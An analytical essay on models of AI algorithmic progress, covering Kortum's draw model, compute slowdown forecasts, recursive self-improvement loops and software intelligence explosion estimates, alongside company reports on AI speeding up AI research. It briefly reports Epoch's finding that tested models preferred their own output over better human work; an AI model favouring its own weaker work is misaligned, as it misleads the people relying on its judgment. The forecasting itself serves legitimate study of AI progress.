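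Counting the great ideas of each decade can't settle whether more research effort produces more of them. Research effort has recently grown about 2.9-fold a year, or roughly 200-fold in five years, and ideas as important as the Transformer have plainly not become 200 times as frequent. This would count against the claim that effort matters if ideas stayed equally hard to find. Across a whole field, however, they get harder to find, which can cancel the growth in effort and leave large ideas arriving at a steady rate. They would also arrive at a steady rate if effort made no difference.

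### The best of many draws

The economist Samuel Kortum modeled rare ideas in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). In his model, each research attempt draws a technique at random, most techniques are poor, and people use only the best one found so far. Progress then depends on the tail of the distribution, which determines how often a draw is exceptionally good.

Suppose the tail follows a Pareto distribution, so that the probability of a technique better than q is

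P(quality > q) = q^(−κ)

After a large number of draws, N, the median quality of the best technique is about (N/ln 2)^(1/κ). If κ is 2, the median is 12 after a hundred draws and 24 after four hundred, and each further doubling also takes four times as many draws.

Luck still matters a great deal. With a hundred draws, the best technique has an 80% chance of falling between 6.6 and 31, a range whose top is 4.7 times its bottom. More research means more draws, which raises both ends of the range but leaves that ratio the same.

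The model also translates directly into the law of algorithmic progress. If A is the quality of the best technique and R is the number of draws per year, then A^κ typically grows in proportion to the total number of draws. This gives

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−κ)·R

so β equals κ, λ equals 1 and the return to research, r, is 1/κ. A κ of 2 means an r of 0.5. An r of about 1, the lower of the two estimates for frontier AI based on OpenAI's spending, would need a κ of about 1. The tail is then so heavy that the 80% range for the best technique spans a factor of 22. In this model, a high return to research goes together with more dependence on single lucky finds, which is not how either side usually presents the matter.

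Kortum's model economy has many goods, each with its own best technique, so good and bad luck in finding techniques largely cancel out across goods. AI progress may work similarly if it combines separate gains in data, training methods and hardware use. Progress has been smooth since 2024, which suggests that it does. Switching to an entirely new learning method would be more like a single draw, so luck would matter more.

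The answer depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, and past draws are weak evidence about draws far better than any yet seen. If quality follows an exponential distribution instead, so that very good techniques are much rarer, doubling the median quality of the best technique found after a hundred draws takes about 144 times as many draws, rather than four times. If the current paradigm sets an upper limit on quality, more draws within it cannot exceed that limit. In these terms, the critics believe that companies are drawing more and more often from a distribution that no longer contains what they need.

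### Do many ordinary researchers add up to an exceptional one?

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI objects to how growth models add up researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, he points out that if R is a simple total, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible.

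In Kortum's model, if Radford's techniques are typically m times as good as a student's and both have the same Pareto tail exponent κ, it takes m^κ students to match him. If he is ten times as good and κ is 2, a hundred students are enough. But if students never have certain kinds of ideas, no number of them will match him. The apple-picking model assumes that AI agents are limited in this way.

Tadepalli formalizes the problem by dividing research into many tasks, all of which contribute to the result. Less capable researchers (in his case AI systems) can do a share h of the tasks, and only experts can do the others. The tasks are complements, with σ below 1. If help with the easier tasks becomes unlimited, the experts can concentrate on the rest, and research output rises to at most

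L·(1−h)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is what the experts would produce if they did everything themselves. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, unlimited help with half of the tasks raises output at most sixfold. Unlimited help with 90% of them raises it by up to about 370-fold.

The formula therefore supports the objection only in part. Cheap labor can never fully replace the expert, but it can make the expert far more productive when it covers most of the work. How much exceptional people limit progress depends mainly on the share of tasks that only they can do, and nobody has measured that share for AI research. The share could also change, and most of Tadepalli's analysis concerns what happens as AI systems learn to do more of the tasks.

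Weighting researchers by their pay, as Bloom and colleagues did, solves the problem only if ten ordinary people can do the job of someone who earns ten times as much, which Tadepalli denies. Still, pay shows that companies consider outstanding researchers scarce and can buy some of what those people provide. Meta, for example, tried to acquire all of SSI, and when Sutskever refused, it hired his co-founder.

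Copying an exceptional mind might also help less than people expect. When Patel asked Sutskever about forecasts in which a million copies of him work in a data center, Sutskever predicted diminishing returns. His reason was much the same as Trammell's, that a field needs people who think differently. This counts against relying on one kind of talent as well as against relying on large numbers of researchers.

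Sutskever contributed to AlexNet, sequence-to-sequence models and GPT-3. This record is weaker evidence for rare talent than it looks, because he was working at some of the best places in the field at the right time, and because people looking back notice those whose projects succeeded. AlexNet is the most convincing example, because he helped build it before he worked at Google.

### Counting effort toward an unknown idea

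To estimate how the hazard of an idea responds to effort, we have to know how much effort is going toward it, which seems impossible for an idea that nobody has had yet. In 1988, as Yudkowsky describes, most AI programs did not go through a long and costly training phase. Researchers programmed a chess player and ran it. A forecaster at the time could not have counted the people working toward enormous training runs, because hardly anyone saw those runs as the goal. We can now identify the early work on neural networks as the relevant effort, but only because we know what it led to. Yudkowsky also dismisses the number of scientific papers as a measure of knowledge, since it is easy to inflate.

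Forecasters can often predict the total number of discoveries without predicting each one. A drug company can estimate how many compounds its research budget will produce, even though it can't name the ones it will sell in twenty years. Estimating a total does not help forecasters predict a single rare idea on the scale of the Transformer.

For a single large idea, the starting hazard (the chance per year of finding it) may not matter very much if research effort is growing. Suppose a forecaster cannot tell whether the hazard is 10% or 1% a year. If it stays constant, the median wait could be 7 years or 69, a range too wide to be useful. But if relevant effort triples every year and the hazard rises in proportion, the median wait is 2.0 or 4.0 years, because effort grows tenfold in about two years. This uncertainty matters much more if effort stops growing, if the growth goes to other work,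 or if more effort doesn't raise the hazard.

The first success of a new idea is hard to forecast, but its spread afterward depends on familiar inputs such as staff, chips and money. Sutskever expects that when one company builds a system that learns like a person, others will not know how it works but will know that something different is possible, which he calls "information". Something similar happened with reasoning models, which DeepSeek and Moonshot AI pursued after OpenAI had shown they were achievable.

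### Has compute started to buy ideas?

Famous open problems in mathematics are a good test, because many exceptional people have tried and failed to solve them. If more inputs can't produce ideas of that quality, AI systems should have solved only the problems that needed long calculations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On December 2 Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) explains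 that an internal Claude model found a counterexample and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

The invariant subspace paper is only five pages long, which suggests that mathematicians had lacked an idea rather than the time to write out a proof. A company found that idea by running a model. This is the strongest evidence so far against the claim that buying more inputs cannot produce rare ideas.

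The implications for AI research are less clear. The mathematicians had already stated their question precisely, whereas a new paradigm usually begins with a question that others had not thought to ask. Proofs are also unusually easy to check, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. This is a pure case of Kortum's best of many draws. By contrast, testing a proposed new way of learning may take months of training runs.

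We also can't tell from these results how the chance of success rises with compute, because the companies have not published the number of failed attempts or what they cost. An older model might have failed even with a thousand times as many attempts. In that case, better models could reach ideas that the older one could not, and the extra compute mattered only indirectly. Companies could test this by giving an old and a new model the same solved problems, after removing the solutions from their training data, and increasing the number of attempts until the old model caught up or clearly stopped improving.

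Chollet's puzzles are another test, because he designed them to measure how well a system learns something unfamiliar. The ARC-AGI-3 version puts a model into small interactive environments without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said in a comment OpenAI published with the results that the model had also become more efficient at learning to solve such environments. OpenAI credits years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, not a new paradigm. Current methods have therefore gone further toward Chollet's goal than many critics expected, although small puzzle worlds leave out most of what people learn.

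In Epoch AI's November 2026 test of six recent models on its own work, however, no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

In Kortum's terms, a model that relies on its first attempt makes only one draw, and a model that picks its own weaker work over better work can't identify the best draw. A company can fix the first problem by running more attempts. The second is harder to fix, because more attempts help little without a reliable way to choose among them. Proof checkers provide this in mathematics. Sutskever describes research taste as partly the conviction to continue when experiments seem to contradict an idea, since the real cause may be a bug, and no automatic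 checker can yet make that distinction reliably.

Ideas in AI research differ in how quickly they can be evaluated. A new optimizer for the nanoGPT speedrun gets a score within minutes, so a company can test thousands of variations and keep whichever trains the model fastest. But a new principle of learning may look worse than existing methods for years, as deep neural networks did, and someone has to decide to keep funding it.

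## What does the model predict when compute slows or AI does the research?

Shortages of power or money may slow the growth of compute, and AI systems may take over much of the research that people do now. Either change would end the steady growth in inputs that makes rival explanations of AI progress hard to tell apart. The law of algorithmic progress gives a forecast for each case, but both depend heavily on what counts as research effort, R.

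### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experimental compute, E, alone determines how fast algorithms improve. R is then simply E, and a shortage of researchers never slows progress. They also treat a model's time horizon, H, as a power function of its effective compute, the product of A and training compute, T:

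H = c·(A·T)^s

Here c is a constant, and s is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. In growth rates,

g_H = s·(g_T + g_A)

On the steady path, g_A = r·g_E. If a company always splits its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, T and E both grow as fast as its total research and development compute, at a rate g_C. That gives

g_H = s·(1 + r)·g_C

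Time horizons therefore grow in proportion to compute. If compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast, because training runs grow more slowly and the company discovers improvements more slowly.

To check the power function, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms were the same. They estimated s at about 0.45. With an r of 0.95, which Ho and Whitfill had estimated for OpenAI, horizons should grow 0.89 times as fast as compute. OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. The agreement is good, but the test covers only two model families, and the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models.

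The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of in 2029 as they would if the old trend continued. For one-month tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. If the leveling off among large models is real, the delays grow, and even the one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

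Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. In a rough calculation with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%. The model's assumption that extra labor can't make up for missing compute matters more. It rules out self-sustaining acceleration from the start, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge.

### Horizons have grown faster than compute

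*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The table shows the slowdown model's predictions for different measures of compute, assuming horizons and compute still grow at the same rate.

| Measure of compute | Growth per year | Predicted doubling time of horizons |
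|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, Epoch AI's recent estimate | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months |
| World stock of AI chips, earlier estimate | 3.3-fold | 7.0 months |
| OpenAI's compute spending, if prices fall 30% a year | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months |
| Anthropic's compute spending, if prices fall 30% a year | 5.7-fold | 4.8 months |
| Growth needed to match METR's trend | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

None of the measures grows fast enough, and poor data on how long the tasks take people is unlikely to explain the gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about those times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

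A likelier explanation is that reinforcement learning grew rapidly from a very small share of compute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after an earlier METR update had already shown tenfold yearly growth, predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. The other obvious explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up research, an effect the slowdown model leaves out.

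The 2033 date is probably too late, even if the proportional rule is right. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings away. That would take nine or ten months at the current pace, or a year and a half at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. Either way, models would reach a one-month horizon by around the start of OpenAI's projected slowdown, so the slowdown could hardly delay it. However, METR has changed its tasks since the forecast, so the old and new horizons are not strictly comparable.

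### When better models find better algorithms

Better algorithms produce more capable models, and if those models do research, they help find even better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition under which this loop keeps accelerating even if compute and human labor stay fixed.

Let u be the proportional rise in research effort when the best model gains one ECI point. Each time A grows by a factor of 2.72, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points, so R grows in proportion to A^(6.5u). Putting this into the law gives a growth rate of A proportional to

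A^(6.5·u·λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if the exponent is positive. Dividing by β turns that into

r · u · 6.5 > 1

With Cunningham and colleagues' r of 1, u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Tripling A adds about 7 ECI points. If each point increases research effort by 15%, compounded continuously, effort also triples. Better models would then provide the growth in effort that companies have so far achieved by hiring people and buying chips.

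The available evidence suggests a smaller response. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped software engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that a more recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives a u of (ln 4)/16, or about 9%. The strength of the loop, defined as r·u·6.5, is then 0.56.

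A loop of that strength still helps. The table shows the factor by which A grows each year after compute and human labor stop growing, assuming that A was tripling beforehand and that λ and β are both 1.

| Year | No loop | Strength 0.56 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 176 |

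In the last column, A would become infinite about halfway through the fifth year. No real technology can do that, so the elasticities would have to fall at some point, but the model doesn't show when.

### How firm is the 9%?

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also describes only people's productivity, while total research effort includes experimental compute. Labor's share of spending in the OpenAI example is 0.41. If its elasticity is the same, making every researcher four times as productive raises R only 1.8-fold.

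But the gain probably wasn't spread evenly over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to be rising because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The table includes a hypothetical case in which the entire gain came in the last eight points. It also includes an r of 2.1, the estimate for tenfold yearly growth in A.

| Assumption about the fourfold gain | u | Loop strength if r is 1 | Loop strength if r is 2.1 |
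|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to all research effort | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Applies only to labor | 3.6% | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Applies to all effort, within the last 8 points | 17% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Applies only to labor, within the last 8 points | 7.1% | 0.46 | 0.98 |

The available data are compatible with a loop anywhere from a quarter of the necessary strength to more than twice the necessary strength. The labor-only figures, which are all below 1, are more realistic because nobody has reported that chips became four times as useful. But 0.98 is so close to 1 that the current figure could be above 1 if the latest models help more than the earlier ones did.

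Spending offers another way to estimate u. A company can get more AI labor by running more copies of a model or using a better model. Cunningham and colleagues use older research on this tradeoff to estimate that one ECI point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more inference compute. If inference makes up 10% of research spending, one point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. To reach the 15% threshold, inference would have to make up at least half of all research spending, a share OpenAI did not give when it reported 100-fold growth.

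Running more copies may also achieve less than this calculation assumes. METR measured how much agents could speed up the training of a small language model, and the agents' gains flattened after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

### If AI revenue pays for more chips

The fixed-compute condition leaves out money. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed a general theory of such linked loops, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. Let y be the proportional rise in revenue per ECI point and S the share of research spending that goes to compute. If investment in chips follows revenue and data is left aside, the condition becomes

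6.5·(r·u + y + r·y·S) > 1

The y term represents larger training runs, and the r·y·S term represents more experiments and inference for research. With r = 1, u = 3.6% and S = 59%, revenue would have to rise by about 7.4% per ECI point.

Each year recently, AI companies' revenue has about tripled while the top ECI score has risen by 14 points, so revenue has grown about 8% per point. That would just satisfy the condition, but it is a generous reading because some of the growth came from customers adopting abilities that models had already had for a while. One company can outbid its rivals for chips, but the whole industry has to wait for new factories and power stations. For the economy as a whole, y is close to zero so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

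This prediction also differs from self-sustaining acceleration because compute keeps growing. A limit on chips would stop the feedback loop that runs through revenue, but not the one that runs through research labor.

### What if AI did all of the research?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, assumes that AI systems can do every research task and holds hardware constant. Suppose one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to halve the compute needed to run a researcher. The same chips can then run two researchers. If each further doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in this simple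 model becomes infinite after eight months.

In the law, this makes R proportional to A, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues' condition gives the same result when u is 1/6.5. On these assumptions, full automation supplies exactly the 15% per ECI point that their calibration requires. If r is 1, it would keep progress at a constant exponential rate.

Eth and Davidson start from the estimates of r that Erdil and colleagues made for computer vision and other software. They raise these estimates to about 1–4 because they leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. They then lower the range to 0.5–2 because researchers made all the past discoveries with a growing supply of compute. Both adjustments are mostly judgment, and the final range doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate.

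They consider training time a smaller obstacle. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company can finish its next training run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. But shortening runs uses up efficiency gains that would otherwise make the model more capable.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include experimental compute directly:

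R = L^a·E^(1−a)

AI labor, L, grows in proportion to A, while E stays fixed. Progress now accelerates only if r·a is above 1. They estimate this product at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which includes an upward adjustment because AI researchers would also become smarter. Without that adjustment, multiplying an a of 0.41 by the two estimates of r for frontier AI would give about 0.4 and 0.9.

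Their simulations give about a 60% chance that more than three years of ordinary AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Much of this comes from an initial jump in speed. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and guess that this would make software progress 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. Such a jump can produce a year of very fast progress even if progress slows afterward. Eth and Davidson calculate that even with an r of only 0.7, AI software could improve about 30-fold in the first year if the first doubling took a month.

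Those results depend on the form of the equation, which sets σ equal to 1, so extra labor always helps. If σ were 0.7 and the weights were equal, the fivefold ceiling would make the median jump of 8 impossible for any λ up to 1.

### Wider ability and cheaper labor

AI systems will probably do some research tasks long before they can do all of them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli models this period with fixed stocks of human researchers and of chips for running AI researchers. In the model, progress accelerates only if the share of tasks AI can do grows fast enough and AI labor gets cheaper fast enough.

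If AI labor needs less compute over time but the range of tasks it can do widens too slowly, the remaining human tasks limit progress. If the range widens but AI labor needs as much compute as before, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks and soon stops gaining from it. Algorithmic efficiency therefore increases the supply of AI researchers, as population growth increases the supply of human ones.

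The cost condition compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance falls 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grows 2.4-fold. The ratio of the continuous growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

The other condition uses METR's time horizons. Tadepalli examined how long people took on 96 of METR's tasks and assumed that research hours are spread over short and long tasks in the same way as the hours in those tasks. On that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research that humans still do. The calculation includes only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from software and gives a return of 3.45, well above 1.

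Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Only the cost condition failed in 37%, only the condition on the range of tasks failed in 7%, and both failed in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates.

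The cost of AI labor matters most because it is so close to the threshold. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. By contrast, at the central estimates, the other return would fall below 1 only if time horizons took more than about 15 months to double. METR's newer doubling time therefore hardly changes the result, although it is much shorter than the 131 days that Tadepalli used.

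The central estimate of 1.07 is fragile because it counts only staff as research effort. If effort also includes experimental compute and grows 2.9-fold a year, as in the example based on OpenAI, the return falls to 0.86. The evidence on task lengths is also weak, because METR chose its tasks to test AI models rather than sampling them from AI researchers' daily work.

### Why scale-dependent innovations weaken the loop

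All these calculations assume that the return to research measured while training runs were growing would still hold after they stop growing. But the largest known gains, from the Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe, increased as developers scaled up. If the AI researchers have a fixed amount of training compute, they lose that part of the growth in A, however good they are.

The size of the correction is uncertain. If A grows only 1.5-fold a year at small scale, so that r is about 0.4, each ECI point must add almost 40% to research effort instead of 15%. One of Tadepalli's four sources for efficiency growth gives an even lower figure. Removing the scale-dependent gains from an earlier version of Gundlach's total leaves a 2.6-fold improvement over 11 years, or about 9% a year. At that rate, the cost condition would fail by a factor of about ten.

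But researchers may have found so many innovations for large runs because companies were building large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with fixed compute would look for ways to use small runs better, as many academics already do. Eth and Davidson worry, by contrast, that each new scale may have given researchers new easy discoveries, which a fixed scale would not. Nobody has tested either idea at a leading company, because none has kept its training compute fixed for years while continuing to invest in research.

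### What companies report

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, described in the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with the Claude Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

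The most striking result is on a narrow task, in which Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times. But if such work takes up a tenth of a research project, doing it 52 times as fast shortens the whole project by only about 10%. Anthropic already faces this kind of bottleneck, since people there now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

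Evidence on research judgment is more mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined the company's overall pace. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range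 for the broader speedup as 1.3-fold to 3-fold and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the speedup from increasing.

This is roughly what the law predicts. If half of the earlier progress came from software and AI caused just over half of the acceleration, then AI made software progress about 1.9 times as fast. The law predicts 1.8 times for a fourfold gain in people's productivity, using the labor elasticity of 0.41 and a λ of 1. The close match is partly luck, because every number in the calculation is rough. A faster pace over one year also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, since Anthropic was buying far more compute at the same time.

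By contrast, Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google DeepMind had found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment. But in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

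Both statements can be true. Ideas get harder to find, so keeping progress steady takes more and more research effort. AI could be providing much of that extra effort without making progress faster. A steady trend is therefore good evidence against self-sustaining acceleration at Google so far, but not against a large contribution from AI.

Time horizons may also exaggerate how much research AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. METR's own tests show that models have weak judgment, too. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff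 found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Why the models disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what each model includes in research effort.

| Model | Source of research effort | Result | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Experimental compute | Halving compute growth halves horizon growth | AI labor |
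| Cunningham and colleagues, calibration | One total that rises with the ECI | Loop at 0.56 of the needed strength | Compute bought with AI revenue |
| Forethought | AI labor | Acceleration if r exceeds 1; r probably 0.5 to 2 | Tasks that only humans can do |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI labor and fixed experimental compute | 60% chance of over three years' progress in under one | Growth in compute |
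| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Human and AI labor | Acceleration in 49% of simulations | Experimental compute |

Whitfill and colleagues leave out labor and predict that progress fades when compute stops growing, while Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute and finds that progress may accelerate. Each result follows largely from the choice of inputs, so neither is a discovery about AI. The evidence on how well labor replaces experimental compute is too weak to rule out either choice.

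Between these extremes, the loop might start and then weaken. Suppose AI does all of the research, r is 2.1, and labor and experimental compute start with equal weights. The loop's initial strength is 2.1 times labor's elasticity of 0.5, or 1.05, so progress accelerates. If σ is 1, labor's elasticity stays at 0.5 and the acceleration continues. If σ is 0.7, the elasticity falls to 0.27 by the time AI labor has grown tenfold, which reduces the loop's strength to 0.57, and progress slows until the company gets more chips.
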